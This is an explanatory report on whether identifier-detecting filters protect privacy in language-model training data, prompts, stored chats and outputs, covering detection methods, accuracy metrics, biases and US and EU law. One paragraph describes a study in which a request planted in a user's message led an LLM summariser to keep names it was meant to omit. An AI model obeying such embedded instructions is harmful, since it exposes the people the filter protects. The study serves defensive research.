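# Do Filters That Detect Names and Identifiers Prevent Privacy Harm in Language Models?

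## What data-protection filters do and what they assume

A data-protection filter is a program that searches text for details such as names, phone numbers, email addresses and account numbers, and removes or hides them before passing the text on. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on these filters because both training data and users' messages contain personal information. Developers train the models on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from the web, and according to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), that material contains millions of instances of personal information. Users also write to the models about their illnesses, jobs and families. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, examined ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India,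 Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages.

A filter can only remove what it looks for, and most filters look for strings that point to a particular person. The evidence is mixed on whether those strings are also the parts of a text that hurt people.

### Identifiers, quasi-identifiers and redaction

An identifier is a string that singles out a person directly, such as a full name, phone number, email address, or account number. The usual term in American law and the software industry is personally identifiable information (PII), which covers identifiers and the data linked to them. What counts as PII depends on the particular law, or on the list of labels a tool uses.

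A quasi-identifier is a fact that identifies no one by itself but can do so when combined with other facts. For example, "dentist" describes many people, but "dentist, aged 61, in a village of nine hundred" may describe only one, even though it includes no name or identifying number.

Every filter has a detector, which marks text it classes as identifiers, and an action that it applies to the marked text. OpenAI (2026) separates the two in its documentation for Privacy Filter, a detector it released in April of that year. The model marks candidates, and the surrounding system masks them, replaces them, raises an alert or passes the text to a human. Removing or covering the marked text is usually called redaction. The text can be replaced with a placeholder, which is a type label, or a surrogate, which is a realistic false value. For example, "Call Ana Ruiz on 555 0142" becomes "Call [PERSON]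 on [PHONE]" with placeholders and might become "Call Joan Peck on 555 0177" with surrogates. Cruder filters block the whole message or delete the whole document.

Two invented texts make the distinction concrete. Text A is a message that someone types into a chatbot:

> I teach physics at the girls' school here and start chemotherapy after half-term; the head must not know yet.

Text B is a clinic's public web page, which gives a doctor's name, address and phone number.

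Text A contains no identifier, but it does contain quasi-identifiers: the subject, the kind of school, an approximate date (half-term is the short break in the middle of a British school term), and the word "here", which indicates a location to any reader who knows roughly where the writer lives. It also reveals a course of cancer treatment and states that the head teacher should not hear of it. A detector that looks only for identifiers misses all of this.

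A filter that masks all three identifiers in Text B leaves a page on which [PERSON] practises at [ADDRESS] and takes calls on [PHONE]. However, OpenAI designed its own detector to leave some information unmasked because it is public.

### Four places where filters act

**The training corpus** is the body of text from which a model learns, and Text B is the sort of page that ends up in it. OpenAI (2025) describes leaving out websites that mainly aggregate personal information, removing duplicate content, and then running its own tool to mask personal details in what remains. Open projects tend to use simpler methods. *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open model, uses pattern rules to find email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that locate a device on the internet) and IBANs (international bank account numbers), and replaces each match with a marker. *The German Commons* (2025), which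 presents a corpus of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, adds phone numbers, credit-card numbers and web addresses to that list.

Neither list includes names or street addresses. The Apertus rules would therefore leave all three of the doctor's details in Text B, and the German Commons rules would replace only the phone number.

Developers use pattern rules mostly because running a model over so much text takes too much computation. Apertus's developers, for example, had hundreds of terabytes to process. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* reports that curators of training data have largely ignored this kind of filtering, or have used pattern rules for the same reason. OpenAI's masking tool is an exception because it builds on a language model.

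If the filter misses a string in the training corpus, the consequences may only show up much later. The model may retain the string and reproduce it for any user. When developers publish the corpus, anyone who downloads it can also read the string.

A prompt is everything the user sends to the model, including attached documents, images and code. A filter can process it before it leaves the user's control. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The user writes a query, a privacy tool in an environment the user trusts produces a protected version, and only that version goes to the model. The tool may then put the original details back into the model's answer. The trusted environment can be larger than one laptop. For example, a bank that gives people access to an outside model could run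 the tool on its own servers.

If this filter fails, the company that runs the model sees the text, and so does anyone who intercepts it on the way. Ganesh and colleagues treat both as possible adversaries. The provider also often knows whose account a prompt came from, and filtering the text cannot change that. If the teacher sends Text A from a personal account while asking how to arrange sick leave, the provider can link the message to the account whatever the filter does to the words. The filter would then do more to protect third parties named in the text than to protect the teacher.

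**Stored and released conversations.** Chats remain stored after the model has answered, and the number of possible readers grows fastest at this stage. OpenAI states on its help pages that authorised staff and outside service providers may open user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or improve the models (unless the user has opted out of that last use).

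Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to help improve its models by reading real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rating the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first but that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that a Privacy Filter model does the removal. Constantin adds that reviewers can see a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user from earlier chats, which sometimes shows where in the world that person may live. For Text A, that summary could tell a reviewer where "here" is.

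Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, also has people review data from users who turn the setting on, and says it removes account identifiers first. Google (2026) tells users of its Gemini chatbot that human reviewers see some of the data, and asks them not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. OpenAI makes nearly the same request in its help pages. Both requests cover messages like Text A, which an identifier filter would let through.

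Courts can also give more people access to chat logs. In a copyright suit that newspapers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she declined to reconsider. OpenAI had proposed to search for conversations that involved the newspapers and produce only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rejection of that proposal, so OpenAI must also hand over chats unrelated to the dispute. The newspapers' side, which is bound by a protective order, will see any identifying details that the de-identification missed.

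In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) publicly released 142,808 conversations with five chatbots, gathered from links that users had chosen to make public. They used Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and similar strings, and had a language model audit the result.

*RealCompanion* (2026) uses a much smaller dataset of conversations that ten people had with a companion app. It replaces names and contact details with surrogates that stay the same across all the files, which keeps each person's story coherent, and it rewords what the participants wrote. It deliberately keeps health information because its benchmark measures how well a model understands someone over time, and a reply that ignores what the person has said about an illness is wrong. A version of Text A could appear in such a release with its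 substance intact. To protect participants, *RealCompanion* relies on the filter, their explicit consent, and terms that forbid anyone to identify or target them.

Zaman and Garimella say companies prepare these logs for advertising, among other uses, but OpenAI states that it does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers.

De-identification can also allow a company to keep a text after its author deletes it. When a user clears a chat, OpenAI deletes it within 30 days unless it needs to keep the chat for security or legal reasons, or has already de-identified it and separated it from the user's account.

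**The model's output.** A detector can scan a response before the user sees it, but OpenAI's public descriptions emphasize training the model to refuse. OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* describes training the models to decline requests for a real person's private information, such as an address or contact details. The company's 2025 overview adds that refusals can extend to information that is already public, so a patient who asks for the phone number in Text B could conceivably be refused. These refusals are learned behavior and involve no separate detector that marks spans, but they serve the same purpose as a filter.

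When the safeguard fails, the person who asked sees the information, and that person could be a stranger, a journalist, an employer or a former partner. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* states that responses may sometimes include personal information about people whose details appear many times on the public internet, such as public figures.

### Four premises

Behind the use of identifier filters in all these places lies a piece of reasoning that people seldom write out in full. It has four premises:

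1. The detector finds the identifiers.
2. Nobody can tie text without identifiers to a person.
3. Text that nobody can tie to a person cannot harm that person.
4. What the detector flags would do harm if it stayed in.

The first three premises form a chain. If the detector finds every identifier and the filter removes what it finds, the remaining text has no identifiers, so nobody can connect it with anyone, and it cannot harm the people it concerns. Whoever holds the text may then keep it, publish it or give it to contractors. Premise 4 concerns the material that the filter removes. Without it, the chain would justify a filter that deletes everything, since an empty page satisfies the first three premises. Together, the four premises imply that the detector flags exactly the material that harms people.

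Few developers would endorse the whole list. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool" and says that treating its output as safe for release is misuse. But people do make decisions on this basis. Zaman and Garimella describe the prevailing practice as removing names, contact details and explicit statements about oneself, on the assumption that the rest is non-personal and safe to circulate. Judge Wang's reasoning in the newspaper case comes close to the same assumption. The legal news service Law360 reported that she held OpenAI had not shown why existing court orders and its own "exhaustive de-identification" of the logs left users inadequately protected. Her argument relies partly on the filter and partly on the court orders, which bind whoever reads the logs.

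Each premise can fail while the others hold. Premise 1 fails when the detector misses a name, perhaps because the name is rare or the writer used initials. A better detector would fix this.

No improvement of that kind would help with premise 2. The detector makes no error when it marks nothing in Text A, because the text contains no identifier. The premise still fails if a colleague recognises the physics teacher from the message. To prevent that, a filter would have to target the subject, the school and the date.

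Premise 3 can fail even if the teacher stays unknown. A company might use the mention of chemotherapy to set a price or choose an advertisement for whoever holds the account, without learning a name. Depending on what counts as a privacy harm, a stranger reading the chat might also harm a writer who didn't expect it to be read. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that they did not think ChatGPT users knew humans were reading their chats.

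Premise 4 fails for Text B if the doctor's phone number harms nobody where the clinic put it. Removing the number would then have no benefit, and patients would lose a number they need. But the same doctor's home number could harm her if it appeared in a post urging people to harass her. So the premise may hold for a string in one document and fail for the same kind of string in another.

The premises are separate, so evidence about one settles little about the others. If a detector catches nearly every name in a test, that supports premise 1 but doesn't show whether the remaining text could expose anyone. An experiment in which an attacker identifies people from filtered text counts against premise 2 only if the filter had removed all the identifiers. If the attacker used a surname that the filter had missed, premise 1 failed instead.

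## Identifiers and how detectors find them

Premise 1 holds better for some identifiers than for others. A card number has a fixed format and follows an arithmetic rule, but a surname can be almost any string of letters, and many surnames are also ordinary words or place names. Developers use three main techniques to find identifiers, and a single tool often combines two or three.

### Pattern rules and checksums

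A pattern rule matches strings by their format. A rule for email addresses matches some characters, an @ sign, more characters and a dot. A rule for US Social Security numbers matches nine digits. These rules run fast, but they can also match unrelated strings with the same format. For example, the Social Security rule would match a nine-digit order number.

For some numbers, a checksum removes most of these false alarms. Card issuers choose the last digit of a card number so that the whole number satisfies the Luhn formula. The formula doubles every second digit, counting from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the remaining digits, and the total must be a multiple of 10. For example, the digits of 53272 from the right are 2, 7, 2, 3 and 5. Doubling the 7 gives 14, which becomes 5, and doubling the 3 gives 6. The total is 2 + 5 + 2 + 6 + 5 =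 20, so the number passes. If someone mistypes it as 53372, the total is 21 and it fails. The check discards roughly nine in ten random lookalikes.

According to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, Presidio verifies the checksums in card numbers, international bank account numbers and British NHS numbers. For US passport, bank account and Social Security numbers, it relies on the pattern and the words around it. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a tool that replaces identifiers with surrogates on the user's device before a prompt is sent. The tool's rule for driving licences applies only if a phrase such as "driver's license" appears within 60 characters of the number.

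None of this helps with names, which have neither a fixed shape nor a checksum.

### Named-entity recognition

Most tools find names with named-entity recognition. Developers train a model on text with the people, organisations and places already marked, and the model learns to mark them in new text from the word itself and the words near it. *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) traces how automated systems moved from word lists, which missed any name that wasn't on the list, to hand-written rules, which covered more cases but broke easily, and then to machine learning. Presidio combines rules with machine learning, using patterns to find numbers and a named-entity model to find people.

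Named-entity recognition finds names whether or not they need to be hidden. *SPY* (Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov, 2025) contrasts a sentence stating that Satya Nadella is the CEO of Microsoft with one giving the home address of an invented Lucy Cechtelar. A named-entity model marks a person in both, although only the second reveals private information.

Savkin and colleagues built a test set around this difference. They had a language model write 4,197 legal questions and 4,491 medical consultations, inserted fake personal details for the author of each text, and then added names, links and numbers that had nothing to do with the author. Only the author's details count as PII. On the legal questions, Presidio found 79% of the authors' names, but only 18% of the strings it marked as names were correct. A model that Savkin and colleagues trained on the medical texts found 93% of the authors'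 names in the legal questions, and 87% of the names it marked were correct. So a model can learn the distinction if its training data has labels that mark it.

Jathanna handles part of the problem with rules. The tool replaces a place name if the user writes that someone lives there, but keeps it if it appears only in a general question, such as one about the tax benefits of Wyoming.

### Token classifiers built from language models

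OpenAI's Privacy Filter uses the third technique. Its engineers started with a small language model trained to predict the next token, which had therefore already learned a good deal about how people write names and addresses. They replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that labels every token in the text. They also changed the model so that each label can depend on the words after the token as well as those before it. Then they trained it on labelled examples, some public and some synthetic, using a model from the GPT-5 family to label public data that lacked labels. The resulting model has 1.5 billion parameters, uses only 50 million of them for any one token, and can run on a laptop.

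Privacy Filter detects eight categories of text: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four token classes, for a token that begins a span, lies inside it, ends it, or forms a span alone. A background class covers all other tokens, for a total of 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 classes.

OpenAI demonstrates the filter on the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St". If each word is one token, the labels are:

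| Token | Class |
|---|---|
| Ben | begin, person |
| Morgan | end, person |
| lives | background |
| at | background |
| 12 | begin, address |
| 3rd | inside, address |
| St | end, address |

The filter then replaces each span with its type and returns "[PRIVATE_PERSON] lives at [PRIVATE_ADDRESS]".

Turning the model's scores into these labels takes another step, because the most probable labels for individual tokens may not form a valid sequence. In an invented example, the model gives "Ben" a probability of 0.55 for beginning a name, 0.25 for being a complete name and 0.20 for background. It gives "Morgan" 0.50 for background, 0.40 for ending a name and 0.10 for being a complete name. Choosing the most probable label for each token would mark "Ben" as the beginning of a name and "Morgan" as background, leaving the name without an end.

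Privacy Filter rules out invalid label sequences and chooses among the rest with the Viterbi algorithm, an efficient method for finding the highest-scoring path. Here, "begin" followed by "end" scores 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22, a complete name followed by background scores 0.125, and two background tokens score 0.10. The first path has the highest score, so the filter masks the whole name.

Users can shift this choice with six settings, each of which adds a bonus or penalty to one kind of step, such as starting or continuing a span. Software Mansion's *Interface*, a developer documentation page for the filter, explains that a higher value for staying in the background leads to fewer false positives. In the example above, a bonus that tripled the score of the two-background path would raise it to 0.30, and Ben Morgan's name would stay in the text. A penalty would make the filter mask more text and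 miss less.

The teacher's message, Text A, should instead come out unchanged if the model follows OpenAI's published definition of each category. The nearest thing to an address is "the girls' school here", but the definition requires a specific location. The nearest thing to a date is "after half-term", but the date category covers birth dates and other dates that identify a private person. No category covers chemotherapy or the wish to keep it from the head teacher. OpenAI presents leaving such details in as a design choice, explaining that it trained the model to prioritise personal identifiers and often to preserve context with no strong link to a person.

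The filter can also mark more than its definitions call for. In the sample email that OpenAI published with its announcement, the filter masked the date of a product launch and the reference number of a project file, even though the date doesn't identify a private person and the number doesn't refer to an account.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers summarise a detector's performance with three numbers. Suppose a document contains 10 identifiers and a detector flags 12 strings, 8 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, is 8/12, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of true items that it flagged, is 8/10, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

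F1 = (2 × 0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a detector can't earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

The tester must also decide whether to score individual tokens or complete spans. If a detector marks "Ben Morgan" and "12 3rd" but misses "St", it has found four of the five identifying tokens with no false alarms, for a token-level F1 of 0.89. If only complete spans count, it got one of two right, for an F1 of 0.50.

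Jathanna measured how much each technique contributes on 1,060 test queries. Pattern rules alone reached an F1 of 0.651. Named-entity recognition added about 0.315, and a small token classifier brought the total to 0.974. Jathanna chose the confidence thresholds using the same test data, so the total is probably somewhat too high.

OpenAI's main result for Privacy Filter is on PII-Masking-300k, a collection of synthetic texts in six languages. It reports a token-level precision of 0.940, a recall of 0.980 and an F1 of 0.960. Staff found that many of the apparent errors were mistakes in the dataset's labels. They then had GPT-5.4 review every string that Privacy Filter had flagged and the dataset had not. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of them as real identifiers, and human reviewers agreed on all 100 that they checked. F1 rose to 0.974 when the strings GPT-5.4 had classified as identifiers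 were no longer counted as false positives.

This correction is reasonable, but it covers only strings that the filter flagged and the dataset had not labelled. OpenAI tried the same review on strings that the dataset had labelled and the filter had not flagged. The model agreed with human reviewers on only 85% of these, so OpenAI left their labels unchanged. Neither review covered identifiers that both the dataset and the filter missed.

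Premise 1 requires the detector to find all the identifiers, and even a recall of 0.98 falls short of that. If a document contains 20 identifiers and the detector has an independent 98% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. About a third of such documents would still contain at least one identifier. Real misses tend to cluster in difficult documents, so the true share of documents with a missed identifier may be lower, but completely cleaning a large archive would still require very high recall.

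Results on real text vary more than this. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, tested detectors on 300 real notes from Antwerp University Hospital. A compact model trained on other notes from the same hospital found 98.9% of the identifying text, about as much as the two human annotators, who found 98.8% and 98.5% when scored against the final agreed labels. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with no local training, found 72.1%. The notes being in Dutch can't explain all of that shortfall, since the filter has a recall of 0.937 on the Dutch part of PII-Masking-300k. Hospital shorthand and a different set of labels probably account for much of it.

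The recall of the hospital's locally trained model fell to 87.0% on notes from a Belgian general practice. OpenAI's detector again redacted too much, removing 11.46% of the non-identifying text in these notes, compared with 0.29% for the hospital's model.

The best evidence for premise 1 also comes from medicine. Hellemans and colleagues describe Philter, a rule-based system that the University of California, San Francisco has used on more than 130 million clinical notes. An external audit found no leftover identifiers in any of the seventeen categories it checked apart from dates. An institution that builds a detector for its own documents and keeps checking it can remove nearly all identifiers. This doesn't show that a general-purpose tool would do as well on unfamiliar text without adaptation.

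### Whose identifiers detectors miss

*REDACT* (2026), a benchmark with 51 types of personal information in 25 languages, criticizes F1 mainly because a high overall score routinely hides severe failures on single types.

For its own stress tests, OpenAI wrote about 1,200 short English examples in each of three forms. In the first, a clue comes before the identifier ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"). In the second, the clue comes after it, and in the third, the identifier stands alone. Overall recall was 0.863 with the clue first, 0.705 with the clue after, and 0.584 with no clue.

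| Type | Recall, no clue | Recall, clue first |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Account number | 0.797 | 1.000 |
| Person's name | 0.885 | 0.994 |
| Phone number | 0.318 | 0.919 |
| Date | 0.220 | 0.894 |
| Secret | 0.361 | 0.708 |
| Address | 0.214 | 0.414 |

A detector can recognize an email address by its format, but it needs the surrounding text to identify a bare phone number. In chat logs, that context may be in an earlier message, as when someone answers a question with only a number. In one test, the user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, then gives the number after a long stretch of other conversation. The filter missed the number more often when it came further from the announcement. Recall fell to 0.674 when digits were written out as words.

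Language makes a difference too. In a further set of synthetic tests, recall ranged from 0.931 for Portuguese and 0.921 for Mandarin down to 0.801 for Hausa. In the tests with the clue first, it was 0.956 for English, but only 0.719 for Arabic, 0.718 for Indonesian and 0.715 for Turkish. (OpenAI gives the English recall as 0.863 in one table and 0.956 in another, apparently for the same 1,181 examples, and doesn't explain the difference. If the lower figure is the comparable one, the gap between languages is smaller.)

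Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on 32 datasets and found a steeper drop. On personal names in general text such as news, the F1 was 0.397 for English, 0.038 for Farsi and 0.027 for Ukrainian. Such text is full of public figures, and Privacy Filter aims to mark only private people, so its design partly explains the low scores. It doesn't explain why Farsi and Ukrainian score so much lower than English. Uppala checked whether the model was splitting words in those scripts into too many pieces, but it splits Hindi words into more pieces than Farsi words and still scores 0.268 on Hindi. The most likely cause is too little training data in some languages, though Uppala couldn't measure this directly.

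Some people's names are also harder to detect than others, even in English. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, bacterium or mineral. They put each name into two-sentence texts that would make sense whether the name referred to a person or to something else. In one, the writer has found "traces of Adomite" at a work site and thinks the culprit spent a few days there. Adomite is a real surname, but most of the models tested took it for a substance, perhaps because adamite is a mineral.

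Pham and colleagues asked ten large language models to find the personal information in these texts. With popular American first names, nine of the ten had a recall above 0.96. With the ambiguous names, the models' average recall ranged from 0.47 to 0.80. GPT-4o's recall fell from 0.98 to 0.57, and it found only a tenth of the names that resemble minerals. Two specialised tools had recalls of 0.76 and 0.63, within the range of the language models.

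These numbers may overstate the problem. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Pham and colleagues chose both the names and the sentences to be confusing. Their 22 human volunteers recognised only about half of a selection of the hardest names as people. A filter that masks organisations may also still mask a name it mistakes for one. However, the errors fall on particular people. Someone called Adomite has the same surname in every document, so a detector that often misses it may repeatedly expose that person while its average recall barely changes.

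A chat model used as a filter can also fail by following instructions in the text it is filtering. Pham and colleagues tested the summarising step of Clio, an Anthropic system that studies how people use Claude and is meant to leave names out of its summaries. They added an ordinary request to the simulated user's message, asking the model to keep a certain term intact even if it looked like a typo. Clio's summariser sometimes applied that request to the summary, and the share of summaries containing the ambiguous name rose from 3.9% to 18.2%. A token classifier such as Privacy Filter outputs only labels, so it doesn't carry out requests like this.

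*Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2020) compared recognition systems on names associated with different racial and ethnic groups. According to Mansfield and colleagues, every system recognised White-associated names more often. Mansfield and colleagues then tested three masking tools by inserting thousands of names into 32 sentences from customer-service chats. Google's tool missed 51.2% of first names associated with Asian and Pacific Islander people and 18.6% of White-associated names that were about equally common. Amazon's tool missed 38.2% and 25.3%, respectively. Presidio missed 29.2% and 25.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second dataset, of children's names from New York, Google's tool missed 56.3% of Black-associated names and 29.2% of White-associated names. All three tools did much better with the full names of members of Congress,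 missing 7% to 13% overall.

These results describe the tools as they were in 2022, and the tools may have improved since. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may be more likely to miss names that were rare in its training data, including ones that follow regional conventions. OpenAI publishes no miss rates by demographic group, so the documentation doesn't show whether the old gaps remain.

### What an F1 score measures

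Privacy Filter's F1 fell from 0.960 to 0.545 on SPY, the set of legal and medical texts. Most of the drop came from precision, which fell to 0.414, while recall was still 0.795. OpenAI attributes the low precision to SPY's policy of counting only the author's details.

Suppose a patient writes a message that gives her own name and phone number and her sister's. Privacy Filter marks all four details. If the label policy covers every private person, precision, recall and F1 are all 1. Under SPY's policy, only the patient's two details count as correct, so the same output has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The sister would probably prefer the first policy because it treats her details as private too.

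OpenAI then trained the model further on SPY's own examples. F1 rose to 0.879 with 1% of the training data and to 0.962 with 10%. Some of the gain came from learning to recognise unfamiliar types of account number, which had lowered recall. But much of it came from learning to leave other people's details in the text, as SPY's labels require. That version of the filter would be worse for an organisation that wants to protect everyone named in a message, despite its much higher score.

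*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares a new detector with rival systems by scoring the same outputs twice, first under the test sets' original labels and then under the paper's own unified labels. The new detector had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons under the original labels and in 11 under the unified ones. Since the models' outputs and thresholds stayed the same, the change of labels alone determined which detector had the highest recall in at least two comparisons.

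Scoring rules can also change the result. Uppala counted only exact spans and got an F1 of 0.453 for Privacy Filter on SPY's legal questions and 0.464 on its medical texts. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, required the type of identifier to match as well as its boundaries, and got 0.360 and 0.386. They used only 100 documents of each kind and work for a company with a competing detector. OpenAI scored individual tokens and got 0.545 on the same dataset, and all three sets of results may be correct under their own rules.

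F1 therefore measures how closely a detector agrees with a particular set of labels, which is useful when those labels match what an organisation wants to remove. This is why OpenAI advises users to test the filter against their own policy before relying on it, and does not guarantee that the filter's output is anonymous.

F1 doesn't measure whether the labels cover the right things. A detector that flags nothing in Text A doesn't change its F1, because the score counts only correct flags, false alarms and misses. If a thousand messages like the teacher's were added to PII-Masking-300k and the filter flagged nothing in them, its F1 would still be 0.960.

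## Personal data in law: lists of identifiers and tests of identifiability

Many organisations start from the law when they choose a detector's labels. Lawmakers can list the details that a holder must remove for information to stop being about a particular person, or they can ask whether anybody could still work out who the person is. American health law allows either approach. EU law uses only the second, which covers much text that a list-based filter would leave unchanged.

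### The HIPAA list

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits what American hospitals, health insurers and their contractors may do with patients' information. Those limits end once the holder has de-identified the information. The simpler way to do this is a method called Safe Harbor. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the online version of US federal regulations (eCFR), describes this method and lists 18 kinds of identifier.

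Twelve of the 18 identifiers are numbers or addresses that pattern rules can often find: phone and fax numbers; email, web and IP addresses; Social Security, medical-record, health-plan, account and licence numbers; and the serial numbers of vehicles and devices. The list also includes names, fingerprints, voice prints and full-face photographs. The holder must remove any location more specific than a state, but may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The holder may keep only the year of any date directly related to the patient, and must group all ages over 89 as "90 or older". The last entry covers "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code".

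This list is longer than the lists used by most filters in language-model development. Apertus's pattern rules, for example, cover two of the 18 entries and part of a third. OpenAI's Privacy Filter covers more of them but has no category for ages.

The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains that under HIPAA a hospital must remove the names of patients and of their relatives, employers and household members, but can leave in the names of doctors. A general-purpose name detector would mask the doctors' names too, so the HIPAA list is narrower in this respect.

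Safe Harbor also has a condition that no list of strings can satisfy. The holder must not have "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. HHS gives four examples of when a holder would fail this condition:

- The record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university.
- The researcher receiving the data has a relative in it and would recognise the sequence of operations.
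- The patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, and the press reported it.
- Someone has told the hospital that the recipient has a way to identify the patients.

The threshold is high, however. HHS defines actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge, and a hospital doesn't acquire it merely by reading studies in which researchers re-identified similar records. HHS takes this position because it intended Safe Harbor to be simple to apply.

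HHS acknowledges that a doctor's free-text account of a patient's history or way of life may give enough context to identify the patient readily. Under Safe Harbor, whether a hospital must remove that context depends on what the hospital knows. If it runs a filter over a million notes and nobody reads them, it probably won't learn that any particular patient is recognisable, so Safe Harbor gives it little reason to check the notes for identifying context.

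Once the data qualifies, HIPAA no longer restricts its use or disclosure, and the hospital needs no contract with the recipient. HHS says the remaining risk of identification is very small but not zero. The rule is therefore based on something close to premise 2, that nobody can tie text without identifiers to a person, and it allows the remaining risk for the sake of simplicity.

HIPAA also applies only to certain holders of health information. If the teacher in Text A tells a doctor about the chemotherapy, HIPAA covers the doctor's record. If the teacher types the same words into an ordinary consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally doesn't apply, because the company that runs the chatbot isn't a healthcare provider, an insurer, or a contractor for either.

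### HIPAA's test

The alternative to Safe Harbor is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the analysis. The expert considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify someone using the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information.

HHS sets no numerical threshold for a "very small" risk and requires no particular degree or certificate of the expert. It explains how experts tend to reason. To tie a record to a person, an attacker needs a record that stands out, a second source that contains names, and a way to connect the two. A blood-sugar reading might be unusual, but it changes from test to test and rarely appears next to a name outside a hospital. A birth date is easier to link because it never changes and appears in public registers.

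HHS cites estimates that birth year, gender and a three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, while a full birth date, gender and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. This difference helps explain why Safe Harbor shortens dates and ZIP codes instead of deleting them.

Whether data is identifiable can depend on circumstances outside the data. When HHS wrote its de-identification guidance, North Carolina's voter register was free and Wisconsin's cost more than $15,000, so an expert might consider the same table riskier in North Carolina. Some experts also put a time limit on their certificates because technology and the supply of public data change. An expert certifying data in 2012 would not have considered an attacker with a language model and a search engine.

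HIPAA has a third arrangement, the limited data set, which combines a shorter list of identifiers to remove with a contract. The hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier but may keep towns, full ZIP codes and dates. It can then share the data only for research, public health or healthcare operations, and the recipient must agree not to identify or contact anyone. The law still treats this data as protected health information. *RealCompanion*'s terms of use serve a similar purpose by private agreement.

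### The GDPR definition

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no equivalent of Safe Harbor. Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". It gives examples of what might identify a person, including names, identification numbers, location data, online identifiers, and factors specific to someone's physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. The definition doesn't limit personal data to these examples.

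Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the GDPR, sets out the test for whether a person is identifiable. The test covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, including singling them out, whether by the holder of the data or by someone else. Relevant factors include the cost, the time needed and the technology available. If nobody can identify the person by such means, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

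A filter built on a list of identifiers is narrower than this definition in two ways. It covers only some of the ways to identify a person, while the GDPR covers any that somebody is reasonably likely to use. For example, a reader who knows the town could identify the teacher in Text A from the subject, school and date. The definition also covers all information that relates to an identifiable person, not only the details that identify them. If the teacher is identifiable, the chemotherapy and the wish to keep it from the head teacher are also personal data. Deleting a name takes this information outside the definition only if the teacher can then no longer be identified.

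The definition also covers information that may do no harm. The doctor's phone number in Text B is personal data even though the clinic published it for patients to use. This doesn't mean that anyone has to delete it. A company that processes personal data needs a lawful reason and has duties towards the person, and the definition determines when those duties start. A developer who treats "personal data" as a list of things to mask is wrong both to treat the definition as a list and to assume that everything it covers must be masked.

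California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, combines a test with a list. It covers information that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or household, and then gives a long list of examples. One of them is inferences that a business draws to build a profile of a consumer's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour, attitudes, intelligence or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general took the view that this includes inferences a business generates internally, even from public information. So if a chatbot company concludes from Text A that its author is a cancer patient and adds this to a profile, the conclusion can itself be personal information in California. No detector could have found it in the message, because the company created it afterwards. (The EU's highest court has likewise extended the special protection for sensitive data to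 some facts that others can deduce.)

### Who has to be able to identify the person?

Recital 26 covers means of identification that could be used by the holder "or by another person", but doesn't specify which other person. If this meant anyone, very little text about people would be anonymous, since the author of a message can always recognise it. If only the current holder's means counted, a company could avoid the law by never looking anyone up. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has spent a decade working out a position between the two.

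In the first major case, Patrick Breyer sued to stop German federal websites he had visited from recording their visitors' IP addresses. These were dynamic addresses, which an internet provider assigns temporarily. The government had the addresses, but only the provider knew which customer had used each one.

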